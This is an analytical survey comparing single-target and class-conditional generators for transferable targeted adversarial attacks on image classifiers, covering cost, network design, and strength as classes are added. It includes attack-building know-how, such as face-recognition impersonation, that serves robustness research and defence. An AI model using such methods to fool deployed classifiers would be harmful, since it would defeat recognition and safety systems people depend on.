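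### Whether sharing saves training time

In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) made the best-known comparison of how much training the two approaches need. They introduced an early generator that takes the target class as an input, and trained it for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 280,000 iterations. Each of their single-target generators took 120,000 iterations, so training one per class would take 120 million, about 430 times as many. With 32 images per iteration, the shared generator processed about 9 million images in training, and the full set of single-target generators would process 3.84 billion.

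The 120 million figure comes from multiplying the figure for one generator by a thousand, since Han and colleagues did not train a thousand generators. The ratio also assumes that both approaches produce equally good results. The shared generator processed about 9,000 images per class, while a single-target generator processed 3.84 million for its one class. The shared generator still succeeded on more than 98% of attempts against its own surrogate, but that rate does not measure how well it works on unseen classifiers.

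Gao and colleagues found a much smaller saving. Their shared generator for ten classes transferred better than TTP, but training it took between 82,060 and 110,769 seconds. On average over four surrogates, this is about 82% of the time for ten TTP generators (the paper's text gives 78.4%, which does not match its table). The saving was small because the shared generator trained for 300 epochs or more, while each TTP generator trained for 30. Since it had to cover ten classes, it was trained on about as many images per class as each TTP generator. The remaining saving may come from its smaller network, which has 4.40 million parameters against TTP's 7.84 million.

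T_C was 2.3 times T₁ for Han and colleagues' thousand classes, but about eight times T₁ for Gao and colleagues' ten. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues trained a shared generator for all ten classes with no more iterations than a single-target one, and it transferred better (67.7% against 58.7% from ResNet-32 to VGG-16). So a shared generator doesn't always need extra training in proportion to its number of classes, at least on small images with few labels. On ImageNet, a shared generator saves much computing time but may transfer less well.

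### Storage is a minor cost

Han and colleagues count 7.84 million parameters in GAP's generator, and Gao and colleagues report the same number for TTP. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights take up about 31 megabytes per class, or 31 gigabytes for a thousand classes. Storing them as 16-bit numbers would halve that. Even at 32 bits, all thousand generators fit on a cheap memory stick, and the ImageNet training photographs take up several times as much space.

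Sharing greatly reduces storage in relative terms. The larger of Han and colleagues' two shared designs has 10.74 million parameters, or 43 megabytes. Its extra 2.9 million parameters, spread over 1,000 classes, come to about 12 kilobytes per class. Gao and colleagues claim to cut storage for ten classes to about a twentieth of TTP's, but in absolute terms this is a reduction from 314 megabytes to 18. Sharing one network among ten classes accounts for a factor of ten, and the smaller design for a further factor of 1.8.

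A thousand generators would not fit at once into the 24 gigabytes of memory on the card that Gao and colleagues used, so the attacker would have to sort the images by target and load one generator at a time. This is a minor inconvenience compared with months of training. Yang and colleagues cite both training time and storage as reasons for reproducing only one earlier generative method for the eight-class protocol, but only the training time is a serious obstacle.

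### The missing comparison at 1,000 classes

For the eight-class protocol, Yang and colleagues trained eight CD-AP generators, one per class, for each surrogate and compared them with their own class-conditional generator. They left single-target generators out of the NIPS 2017 contest's test, in which targets come from all 1,000 classes, because they would have had to train 1,000 of them, so the results don't show how the two approaches compare at that scale. On that test, their own set of 20 generators, each covering 50 classes, had a transfer average of 29.1%, against 2.0% for the Logit attack.

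The test suits single-target generators very poorly, because the attacker would train each one for hours and use it on about one of the 1,000 images. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to save computing time, but it means that the 29.1% is compared only with iterative attacks. The result therefore shows that generators can outperform iterative attacks across all of ImageNet's classes, but not how much strength the attacker loses by putting 50 classes into each generator.

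Researchers could have answered that question with much less compute by training single-target generators for 50 randomly chosen classes, pushing all 1,000 images towards each, and comparing the results with those of the shared generators on the same classes. At the speeds Gao and colleagues measured for TTP, the training would take about a week on one card.

### When the attacker wants only one class

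An attacker with a single goal, such as impersonating one person, trains one generator and stores 31 megabytes, however large C is. A shared generator would take longer to train in most of the experiments above, and its ability to target other classes would be useless to this attacker. Going by Han and colleagues' iteration counts, sharing starts to save training time at three ImageNet classes. Gao and colleagues' ten-class generator saves time only for an attacker who wants to target at least nine of the ten classes.

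Training time does matter when an attacker has to choose targets at short notice. A single-target generator needs hours of training for each new target before it can produce a perturbation, while a shared generator that already covers the class can produce one immediately. The attacker might shorten the wait by fine-tuning a shared generator on the new class.

The need to train a generator for every class is greatest for people who test or defend classifiers, because they cannot know which class an attacker will choose. Han and colleagues tested this defense on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning a classifier on correctly labeled adversarial images, then attacking it with an iterative method. At the largest perturbation they tested, the original classifier got 10.6% of images right. Fine-tuning on the output of one GAP generator, which covers one class, raised this to 63.4%. Using five generators raised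 it to 73.9%, and using ten raised it to 79.1%. One shared generator covering all ten classes raised it to 81.1%.

The objection therefore limits the argument about training time to people who need many classes. If a single-target generator is stronger on its one class, robustness tests that use only shared generators to save time will also underestimate the danger from an attacker who cares about only that class and can easily train a generator for it.

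## How one generator is made to serve many classes

The attacker trains a single-target generator toward one class, fixed before training begins. To train a class-conditional generator, the attacker instead draws a random target class for each training image and gives both to the generator. The rest of the training step is the same.

### Averaging the loss over classes

The single-target objective is

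min_θ E_x [J(f(x + G(x)), c)]

and the class-conditional objective, in the form that Yang and colleagues use, is

min_θ E_{x,c} [J(f(x + G(x, c)), c)].

E is an average, J is usually cross-entropy, and the budget ε applies as before. The single-target formula averages over images only, because c is a constant. In the class-conditional formula c is a random variable, so the average also runs over classes and the generator must take c as an input.

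If the attacker draws C classes with equal probability, the class-conditional objective is the same as

(1/C) Σ_c E_x [J(f(x + G(x, c)), c)],

which is the average of C single-target losses, all computed with the same weights θ. A network with separate weights for each class could lower these losses one at a time, and training it would amount to training C single-target generators. With shared weights, a change that lowers the loss for "sea lion" may raise it for "viaduct".

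The objective also forces the generator to make different perturbations for different target classes. A generator that ignored its class input would produce the same perturbed image for every target, so it would succeed on at most one of the C targets. Its average cross-entropy could not fall below log C, which is 2.1 for eight classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

Most methods exclude the image's own class when they choose a target class, since the generator learns little from pushing a photograph of a sea lion towards "sea lion".

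### Where the class enters the network

The simplest way to represent a class is with a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class. Sun and colleagues point out that such a label contains no visual information. The generator therefore has to learn what a sea lion, for example, looks like entirely from the surrogate's gradient during training.

Han and colleagues built the first generator to cover every class of a dataset with one network and called it MAN, for Multi-target Adversarial Network. An encoder shrinks the image to a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that each record where some visual feature occurs. MAN combines the class with these maps before a decoder turns them into the perturbed image. There are two versions:

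- MANc copies the one-hot vector to every position of the grid, which gives one extra map per class, and stacks these maps on top of the image's own. A convolution layer then reduces the stack to its former size.
- MANr passes the one-hot vector through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, and multiplies the map by that number.

Concatenation copies the same label to every position, so the label's only effect in the next convolution is to add a class-dependent constant to each output map, with slight differences at the edges of the grid. MANc thus shifts the feature maps by an amount that depends on the class, and MANr rescales them. Neither specifies where in the image to draw anything, so the decoder has to determine that from the image's features.

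*GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also concatenates the label, but later in the network, after the residual blocks and just before the layers that enlarge the output. Most of the computation is therefore the same for every target, and only the few remaining layers can fit the class to the image. For an untargeted attack, the attacker enters a vector of zeros instead of a label. The generator is trained to respond to this input by targeting the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

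*CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) supplies the class at the network's input. The network stores a grid of trainable numbers for each class, with the same height and width as the image, and adjusts these grids during training along with its other weights. Its input consists of the image's three colour channels, the grid for the target class, the grid for the image's true class and a class activation map, which marks the regions that led a classifier to its original answer. Unlike a copied one-hot vector, a grid can hold a spatial pattern because its values can differ from pixel to pixel. A grid of 224 by 224 numbers for each of 1,000 classes comes to about 50 million numbers, which take up 192 of CAG's 222 megabytes.

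Phan and colleagues plotted CAG's grids for CIFAR-10 after 500 epochs and found that similar classes, such as car and truck or dog and cat, lay close together. The loss has no term for similarity between classes, so the network must have learned it from the classifier's gradients.

### What the early designs achieved

MAN's perturbation budget differs from the one in the eight-class protocol. Han and colleagues penalized perturbation size in the training loss, and for the tests they rescaled each perturbation to a Euclidean length of 10√N, where N is the number of pixel values. The root-mean-square change is therefore 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, but a single value may change by much more than 16.

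They first trained MAN with the class held fixed, so that they could compare it with GAP, and then trained the shared version for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. These are the targeted success rates:

| Surrogate and victim | GAP, one class (%) | MANc, one class (%) | MANr, one class (%) | MANc, all classes (%) | MANr, all classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to VGG-19 | 70.8 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 54.2 |
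| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152 to ResNet-101 | 73.5 | 52.8 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 49.7 |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | 19.2 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

In the one-class comparison, MANc clearly beats GAP with VGG-16 as the source model but does much worse than GAP with ResNet-152, while MANr matches or slightly beats GAP throughout. Han and colleagues think MAN does better because the label branch gives the generator extra guidance. That explanation is hard to accept for a generator with a fixed class, because the branch then outputs the same numbers for every image. The extra layers may still have made training easier.

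Han and colleagues warn that the one-class and all-class columns come from different tests. The one-class generators had a single target, while the shared generators had ten random targets for each of 5,000 images. In both columns, perturbations transfer well between networks of the same family and poorly between VGG and ResNet. Han and colleagues suggest that ImageNet has too many categories for targeted attacks to transfer between architectures, but later generators transferred well with the same 1,000 labels, so the number of labels cannot be the main obstacle.

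The fairest test of sharing is the previous section's CIFAR-10 comparison at equal training. The shared generator, a MANr, led by 9 points on VGG-16, 6.5 on VGG-19 and 3 on ResNet-14. Han and colleagues conjecture that competition between target labels pushes the generator towards features that generalise. The result is consistent with that conjecture, but any other benefit of training on varied targets could also explain it.

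There is much less evidence for GAP++. Mao and colleagues used only MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and attacked the same classifiers they had trained against. On five MNIST targets, the shared generator had an average success rate of 12.5%, compared with 12.2% for five separate GAP generators. Sharing evidently did no harm, but both rates are low for attacks with access to the classifier's weights. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that GAP++ transfers weakly.

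CAG's reported figures are far higher. Phan and colleagues found that training against one ImageNet classifier took too long to converge, so they trained against ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 together. In a test with five target classes and 10,000 images, CAG averaged 94.6% against three unseen classifiers, while GAP generators with the same network design averaged 85.7%. With targets from all 1,000 classes, CAG still averaged 93.4%.

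The three unseen classifiers were ResNet-34, VGG-13 and DenseNet-169, each a larger sibling of one of the surrogates. MAN's results show how much easier transfer within an architecture family is. CAG also randomly deletes parts of the perturbation during training so that the perturbation will not depend on features peculiar to one classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a single surrogate, this raised the average success rate on unseen classifiers from 83.8% to 89.2%. GAP had no such step, so some of CAG's lead over GAP probably comes from the random deletion rather than from sharing a generator.

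CAG's loss includes a term based on activation maps, meant to help the attack survive defences. It favours perturbations that keep the classifier's attention on the same part of the image, since many defences avoid altering the main object. The results do not clearly show that this helps. Without any defence, the unseen classifiers correctly labelled 2.5% of CAG's images and 42.2% of those from a basic iterative attack. A defence that shuffles nearby pixels raised these figures to 33.6% and 57.3%. CAG remained the stronger attack, but the defence improved accuracy by about twice as many percentage points on its images.

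### From a one-hot vector to a perturbation in C-GSP

C-GSP, the class-conditional generator of Yang and colleagues, is closest in design to MANc. The letters refer to the "semantic pattern" that its conditional generator produces. For an image x and a class c, it works as follows:

1. Write c as a one-hot vector of K numbers.
2. Pass this through a mapping network, a few fully connected layers followed by a normalisation layer, to get a target vector w of M numbers.
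3. Pass x through the encoder to get N feature maps, each H by W.
4. Copy w to every one of the H × W positions, which gives M more maps.
5. Stack the two sets, giving N + M maps.
6. Pass the stack through the rest of the network, which enlarges it to an output u the size of the image.
7. Compute the perturbation d = ε · tanh(u) and add it to x.

The mapping network is the main change from MANc. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so the vector for "sea lion" is no closer to the vector for another seal than to the one for a viaduct. A learned w can place classes closer together or further apart wherever that lowers the loss. It also lets the number of extra maps differ from the number of classes.

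The last operation keeps the perturbation within the budget because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the output would change one pixel value by 32 and another by 10, with a budget of 16. Clipping gives 16 and 10, while tanh gives about 15.4 and 8.9. More importantly, once clipping has cut a value off at 16, small changes in the generator's output don't affect the image, so the gradient for that value is zero and training cannot correct it. The slope of tanh at the same point is about 7% of its maximum, which is small but enough for the value to recover.

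At each training step, the attacker draws 32 images at random and, independently, 32 classes. With eight classes, each appears about four times per step. The mapping network turns the classes into target vectors, the generator perturbs each image towards its own class, and the surrogate classifies the perturbed images. The attacker then averages the cross-entropy over the batch and updates the weights. Yang and colleagues also blur the perturbation slightly during training. CD-AP applied such a blur only after training, when the generator could no longer adapt to it.

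Yang and colleagues tried two changes that failed. Replacing the encoder and decoder with the design of BigGAN, an image generator that starts from random noise, made the attack very weak even against the surrogate. Training their own design on noise instead of photographs gave a similarly weak attack. This kind of generator seems to need a large and varied set of real images, even though it never uses their labels.

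### One generator against eight

On the eight-class protocol, Yang and colleagues compared one C-GSP generator with eight CD-AP generators, each trained for a single class:

| Classifiers under attack | Eight CD-AP, from Inception-v3 (%) | One C-GSP, from Inception-v3 (%) | Eight CD-AP, from ResNet-152 (%) | One C-GSP, from ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 94.2 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 93.2 |
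| Six unseen classifiers (transfer average) | 45.1 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Three adversarially trained classifiers | 1.6 | 36.4 | 14.3 | 31.2 |

The shared generator did better on all twelve pairs of surrogate and ordinarily trained victim, by 2.4 to 11.8 points, and slightly worse on the surrogates themselves. A generator that overfits less to its surrogate would show this pattern, which Han and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10. But C-GSP also differs from CD-AP in its tanh and blur, so the six-point lead does not isolate the effect of sharing.

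The largest gap is on adversarially trained classifiers, where the blur is the more likely cause. Earlier work found that smooth perturbations transfer better to such classifiers. Blurring CD-AP's perturbations after training raised its success rate against them only from 1.6% to 5.1% with Inception-v3 as the source model, and cut the transfer average on ordinary classifiers by about half. Blurring during training lets the generator learn patterns that still work when smoothed.

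Yang and colleagues compared C-GSP in an appendix with TTP, a stronger single-target method than CD-AP. With Inception-v3 as the source model, eight TTP generators had an average success rate of 46.0% on the six unseen classifiers, 5 points below C-GSP. Inception-ResNet-v2 accounted for more than a third of the total difference, with 66.6% for C-GSP and 55.3% for TTP.

The same objective works for face recognition if the attacker replaces the cross-entropy with a distance between faces. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained a generator to make photographs pass as any of five chosen people. It succeeded in 57.9% of attempts on average against four unseen recognition systems, compared with 27.2% for an iterative attack with random resizing. To cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, however, they divided the classes among twenty generators.

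### Perturbations that look like the target class

Yang and colleagues used C-GSP to generate the perturbations described in the opening section, which they tested on unseen classifiers without the photographs. The classifiers' mean confidence in the target class was between 0.35 and 0.46. A single network can evidently store several recognisable class patterns and produce whichever one the attacker selects.

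Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's full set of class scores for a perturbation alone with its scores for the perturbed photograph. For C-GSP, the two sets were closely correlated, which suggests that the perturbation mostly determines the classifier's prediction for the perturbed photograph. In most of their examples, a person can also see a pattern in the perturbation, such as the repeated arches of a viaduct.

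The patterns depend only partly on the training images. A generator trained on 50,000 comic book pictures produced much the same shapes as one trained on ImageNet, though its mean success rate on three unseen classifiers was 61.6%, compared with 78.3% for the ImageNet generator. Comic books contain few examples of target classes such as viaducts, so the shapes must come mainly from the surrogate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the patterns transfer because classifiers trained on the same photographs learn similar features for each class.

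### Aiming at typical examples of the class

Gao and colleagues' shared generator, ESMA (Easy Sample Matching Attack), learns from real photographs of the target class, as TTP does, but imitates only typical ones.

Their reasoning starts from where classifiers agree. They define the local density around a training example as the number of examples of the same class within a distance r, divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. One of their theorems concerns two networks whose average outputs on the n examples in such a neighbourhood differ by at most γ. On new images of the class from the same neighbourhood, their average outputs can then differ by no more than about

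γ + A · √(K / n),

where K is the number of classes and A stands for constants and logarithms. The more densely the examples are packed, the larger n is and the closer the two networks must be. A perturbation that moves an image into a dense region should therefore have a similar effect on both. The theorem gives no value for the constants, and Gao and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows. For photographs, it gives a reason to try the idea but does not predict how much the idea will help.

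Measuring density directly is impractical for images with so many pixels, so Gao and colleagues look for "easy" examples instead. When a classifier is only partly trained, its loss has fallen furthest where examples are plentiful, because those regions have contributed more of the updates. The attacker can therefore stop training early and choose as anchors for the attack the photographs of each class whose loss is lowest and changes least when the image is slightly altered.

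Gao and colleagues tested the anchors without a generator by running three iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 that moved each image's output towards that of an anchor. Easy anchors beat randomly chosen ones by 1 to 3 points in all 18 comparisons. They also beat ordinary cross-entropy every time, but always by less than 1 point. The choice of anchor clearly matters if the attacker is matching examples, but this test gives little reason to prefer matching to cross-entropy.

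ESMA trains in two stages. It first learns a vector for each class, arranging the vectors so that the distances between them mirror the distances between the surrogate's average outputs for those classes. Gao and colleagues had found that without this guidance some vectors clustered together, which made the classes harder to tell apart. In the second stage, the vectors stay fixed. For each training image, ESMA draws a target class and one of that class's anchors, then adjusts the generator to bring the surrogate's features for the perturbed image closer to those for the anchor.

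ESMA feeds the class vector into every residual block, where a small layer converts it into one number per feature map and adds that number to the whole map. MANc and C-GSP use the same kind of shift, but ESMA repeats it throughout the network, so later layers do not have to preserve the class information from a single early input.

Gao and colleagues tested ESMA on the ten ImageNet classes from TTP's main experiment. They pushed the 450 validation images of the other nine classes towards each target, making 4,500 attempts for each pair of models. The success rates below are averages over seven unseen classifiers, and the times are for training on one graphics card:

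| Surrogate | One C-GSP generator (%) | Ten TTP generators (%) | One ESMA generator (%) | TTP training (hours) | ESMA training (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.9 | 43.1 | 51.8 | 26.5 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.2 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 36.7 | 26.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.2 | 34.7 | 38.9 | 30.5 | 26.8 |
| VGG-19 | 15.5 | 17.2 | 20.3 | 36.5 | 30.8 |

ESMA beat TTP on all 28 pairs of surrogate and victim, while using about a twentieth of the storage and somewhat less training time. The average lead ranged from 3 to 9 points. When Gao and colleagues trained both methods against three surrogates at once, ESMA scored 60.9% and TTP 56.9%. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security*, a follow-up from 2024, adds a version of ESMA that trains on blends of images and reports that both versions transfer better than TTP on ImageNet.

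It is less certain that ESMA succeeds by moving images into regions dense with target-class photographs, as its designers propose. They measured the density of target-class photographs around each of the 450 test images before and after the attack. With a budget of 16, the number of images in the denser half of the scale rose by 15, from 268 to 283, but the attack usually succeeds on far more than 15 images. In their ablation, removing the class-vector training made the attack much weaker, and replacing easy anchors with random ones also reduced its success. Both parts could help without moving images into dense regions, because the generator may be copying features that classifiers strongly associate with the class, as C-GSP does.

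The two papers also report conflicting results for C-GSP. It beat TTP by 5 points in Yang and colleagues' test, but in Gao and colleagues' test it lost to TTP by 2 to 6 points with every surrogate. The training data may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues trained on the whole of ImageNet, whereas Gao and colleagues used 13,000 photographs, all from the ten target classes. Such a small set may have less effect on TTP and ESMA, which learn from real examples of the target class, than on C-GSP, which learns about the class only through the surrogate's labels.

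## Why strength falls as classes are added, and splitting classes among several generators

One C-GSP generator beat eight single-target generators on the eight-class protocol, but a shared generator gets weaker as target classes are added. Yang and colleagues therefore used twenty generators to cover all of ImageNet's classes.

### The measured decline

Yang and colleagues plotted C-GSP's success rate against Inception-v3 and VGG-16 for 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 target classes. They report that the generator performs well up to a moderate number of classes and then declines. The chart's scale runs only from 70% to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with their main test, where a generator for just eight classes, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, succeeded on 45.0% of attempts against VGG-16. They don't name the surrogate or the target classes used for the chart, so it is better evidence that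 success falls than of how much it falls.

Fang and colleagues measured the decline on six unseen classifiers, comparing C-GSP with CGNC, their own shared generator, which receives a text description of the class instead of a one-hot vector. Both methods weakened as the number of classes rose from 8 to 200. With ResNet-152 as surrogate, CGNC led by 17.9 points at 8 classes (58.4% against 40.5%) and by 14.7 points at 200. Their chart's axis starts at 15%, so at 200 classes C-GSP probably still scored at least 15% and CGNC about 30% or more.

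Fang and colleagues describe CGNC as less sensitive to the number of classes, citing its gentler decline with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. With ResNet-152, however, CGNC started much higher than C-GSP but lost about 3 points more.

Some of the decline may come from differences in the target classes rather than from sharing a generator. An average over 200 classes includes at least 192 targets that the eight-class average leaves out, and some targets are much harder than others. Even among the usual eight, CGNC's success rate with ResNet-152 as the source model ranged from 46.0% to 75.6%. In the tests of single-target generators described earlier, CD-AP's success rate fell by 18 points when the number of targets rose from ten to 100, even though each generator still learned only one class.

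Anyone could check how much of the decline remains when the targets stay the same, without training anything. The C-GSP paper's code repository, *C-GSP* by ShawnXYang, offers an eight-class generator and all twenty 50-class generators for download. The test would be to push the same images towards the eight standard classes with both kinds of generator and compare the results.

### Limited capacity

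The most common explanation is that a network with a fixed number of weights can learn only so many patterns. Yang and colleagues explain their curve this way. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a paper on iterative attacks, also attributes the limit on classes per generator to "limited representative capacity". In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak transfer of multi-target generators in general to limited capacity.

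Han and colleagues' MAN is the best evidence against a simple version of this explanation. It covered all 1,000 classes with about 10 million parameters and still almost always fooled its own surrogate, so a network of that size evidently has enough capacity for 1,000 patterns that fool one classifier. Patterns that also fool other classifiers may need more capacity, which would explain why transfer weakens first.

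CAG fits the capacity explanation better. It lost only about a point going from five classes to 1,000, and its capacity grows with the number of targets because it stores a separate grid for each. But the test was easy because the victim models were closely related to the surrogates.

Dual-Flow uses a different kind of network, adapting a pretrained diffusion model, which generates an image from noise in many small steps. On the eight-class protocol with Inception-v3 as surrogate, one shared model had a transfer average of 74.0%, 2.8 points below the 76.8% average of versions specialised for single classes. Such a small loss would be expected from a more capable network if limited capacity is the problem, but the result doesn't show what would happen at 200 classes.

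Yang and colleagues did not vary the size of C-GSP's network to test the effect of capacity. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the fall in strength to difficulty getting the training loss to converge, which a small network or too little training could cause.

### Interference between similar classes

Yang and colleagues also propose that similar target classes get in each other's way. The surrogate's final layer suggests why. Let h be the list of features that the surrogate computes from an image just before that layer, and let d_a and d_b be the weights that the layer uses for classes a and b. Leaving out a small constant for each class, the difference between their scores is

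(d_a − d_b) · h.

For two breeds of cat, d_a and d_b are nearly the same, so even a large change in h may barely separate the scores. The generator has to produce a different pattern for each breed with the same weights. An update that makes it draw more fur and whiskers for one breed may also change what it draws for the other.

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained one generator on ten classes with similar final-layer weights and another on ten diverse classes. The generator for the similar classes reached a worse training loss and transferred less well.

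Another possible explanation for this result is that classes with close neighbours are hard targets for any generator, including one trained on a single class. The surrogate scores all 1,000 classes, whatever list the generator trains on, so a perturbation aimed at "tabby" must make "tabby" score higher than "tiger cat" even if "tiger cat" is not a target. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by training single-target generators on the same classes, or by placing one class in both a similar group and a diverse group, but they report neither experiment.

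### Less training for each class

A simpler explanation gets much less attention in these papers. A shared generator has to divide its training among its targets. With ten epochs on the full ImageNet training set, each of C classes gets 10 / C epochs:

| Classes sharing the generator | Epochs per class | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 0.5 | 640,000 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 256,000 |
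| 100 | 0.1 | 128,000 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 64,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 12,800 |

A single-target TTP generator trains on a million images. When a shared generator covers eight classes, each class gets more than that, but with 200 classes, each gets only about a sixteenth of that million.

The table applies only if the researchers did not train longer when they added classes, and there is no sign that they did. Fang and colleagues report training for ten epochs and do not mention training longer for their larger sets. The C-GSP training commands in ShawnXYang's repository also specify ten epochs, but they cover only the eight-class generators, not the 50-class ones.

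There is good evidence that the amount of training data matters. Fang, Kong and colleagues, in their *Supplementary Material for "CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks"*, kept the eight target classes fixed and trained on smaller parts of ImageNet. These are the transfer averages with ResNet-152 as surrogate:

| Share of ImageNet used | C-GSP (%) | CGNC (%) |
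|---|---|---|
| All | 40.5 | 58.4 |
| Three quarters | 38.2 | 51.2 |
| Half | 29.0 | 45.8 |
| One quarter | 25.7 | 37.9 |

Cutting the training data to a quarter lowered CGNC's score by 20.5 points and C-GSP's by 14.9, with the number of classes and network size unchanged. If training still lasted ten epochs, which Fang and colleagues do not specify, each class received 400,000 images. Training a 32-class generator on all of ImageNet for ten epochs would also give each class 400,000 images.

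But using a quarter of the data differs slightly from having four times as many classes. The smaller dataset has less variety, and every part of the network gets fewer updates. A generator with more classes still trains on every photograph and can learn things from each one that help with any target.

The two sets of results suggest that a class benefits substantially from images used to train the generator on other classes. CGNC lost about 8 points when its data fell from half of ImageNet to a quarter. As a rough extrapolation, if it lost another 8 points with each further halving, its success rate would be about 17% with a twenty-fifth of the data. Going from eight classes to 200 also leaves each class with a twenty-fifth of the images, yet CGNC's success rate seems to have stayed at about 30% or more.

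### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time and scoring every generator on the same target classes:

- To test for too little training, they could train a 200-class generator for 250 epochs, which gives each class the same 1.25 epochs as in the eight-class case. If its success rate recovers, the shorter training was to blame.
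- To test for limited capacity, they could widen the network and keep the classes and the training schedule fixed.
- To test for interference, they could keep the number of classes fixed and train a class once alongside similar classes and once alongside different ones.

At 13 milliseconds per surrogate pass, the passes alone in the 250-epoch run would take 48 days. A much faster test is to train an eight-class generator for only 0.4 epochs instead, which gives each class 64,000 images, as many as it would get in a 200-class generator. The surrogate passes then take less than two hours. If this generator still beats the 200-class one on the same eight targets, too little training per class cannot be the whole explanation. If it does worse, the result is harder to interpret, because such a short run also leaves the shared parts of the network undertrained.

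### How C-GSP divides the classes

Yang and colleagues responded to both capacity and interference by training several generators, each with a small and varied list of targets. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take the weight vector d_c that the surrogate's final layer uses for each class c. It serves as a summary of the features that the surrogate associates with the class.
2. Compute the similarity between every pair of classes with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, Lᵢⱼ = exp(−‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.
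3. Draw a group of k classes with a k-determinantal point process, or k-DPP. This is a random draw that favours groups whose members differ from one another.
4. Repeat until all K classes belong to one of K / k groups.
5. Train one class-conditional generator for each group.

In a k-DPP, the probability of drawing a group S is proportional to det(L_S), the determinant of the matrix of similarities among its members. For two classes with similarity s, the matrix has 1s on its diagonal and s elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − s², which is close to 1 for unrelated classes and close to 0 for near-duplicates.

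There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 classes out of 1,000, far too many to compute a determinant for each. The sampling algorithm avoids this by splitting L into its eigenvectors and choosing k of them at random, with a preference for those with large eigenvalues. It then picks the classes one at a time. With V as the set of vectors still in use, the probability of picking class i is

P(i) = (1 / |V|) Σ vᵢ²,

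where the sum runs over the vectors v in V and vᵢ is the entry of v for class i. After each pick, the algorithm removes one dimension from V, so that the remaining vectors all have a zero for the class it has just picked. This also shrinks their entries for similar classes, which makes those classes less likely to come next.

### A small example

Suppose an attacker wants to divide "tabby", "tiger cat", "viaduct" and "lemon" between two generators. Let the two cats have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair a similarity of 0.1. (These numbers are invented for the example.) The determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for the two cats and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for each of the other five pairs. Dividing by the total of 5.14 gives the probability that each pair forms the first group:

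| First group | Determinant | Probability (%) | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby, tiger cat | 0.19 | 3.7 | Viaduct, lemon |
| Viaduct, lemon | 0.99 | 19.3 | Tabby, tiger cat |
| Any of the four pairs with one cat | 0.99 each | 77.0 in total | The other cat and the other object |

The draw rarely puts both cats in the first group, but often leaves both for the second. Overall, they share a generator 23% of the time, compared with 33% if the attacker splits the classes completely at random. The k-DPP draws each group to be diverse, but doesn't account for how similar the leftover classes are.

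The same thing can happen with 1,000 classes. Once 19 groups of 50 are filled, the remaining 50 classes have to form the last group, however similar they are. Some similar classes will also share a generator under any split, because about 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. Dividing the breeds equally among twenty generators would still give each generator about six.

It is also unclear how much the k-DPP helps in practice. Yang and colleagues compared diverse groups with deliberately similar ones, but an attacker without a k-DPP would probably choose groups at random, and a random selection of 50 ImageNet classes is already fairly diverse. A comparison with random groups would have shown whether the k-DPP is worth using.

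### Covering all 1,000 classes with twenty generators or five

The twenty C-GSP generators, each covering 50 classes, averaged 29.1% transfer success on the NIPS 2017 contest's test. Success was highest on Inception-ResNet-v2, at 37.4%, and was 25.0% on ResNet-152. The best iterative attack in the comparison averaged 2.5%, and no iterative attack exceeded 4.7% on any victim model.

The 29.1% is 22 points below C-GSP's average on the eight-class protocol. The increase from eight classes per generator to 50 could account for much less than the full drop, because the targets changed as well. CD-AP, which uses a similar loss, lost almost as much from a change of targets alone.

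Fang and colleagues argue that with a better generator, the classes can be split into fewer groups. They write that, with Inception-v3 as surrogate, five CGNC generators with 200 classes each can perform comparably to twenty C-GSP generators with 50 each. This is plausible, but they give no 1,000-class results to support it. The claim probably rests on comparing CGNC at 200 classes with C-GSP at 50 on their curves. If so, it assumes that four more CGNC generators would do equally well on the other 800 classes.

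Going from twenty generators to five looks like a fourfold saving, but the saving in computation is smaller. C-GSP passes one perturbed version of each training image through the surrogate, while CGNC passes two, one of them made from an altered copy of the image. With ten epochs per generator and 13 milliseconds per pass, the costs compare as follows:

| Generators for all 1,000 classes | Classes per generator | Surrogate passes | Time for the passes | Transfer average from Inception-v3 |
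|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 C-GSP | 1,000 | 12.8 million | 46 hours | Not reported |
| 5 CGNC | 200 | 128 million | 19 days | Said to be comparable to 20 C-GSP |
| 20 C-GSP | 50 | 256 million | 39 days | 29.1% |
| 1,000 single-target generators, one version per image | 1 | 12.8 billion | 5.3 years | Not reported |

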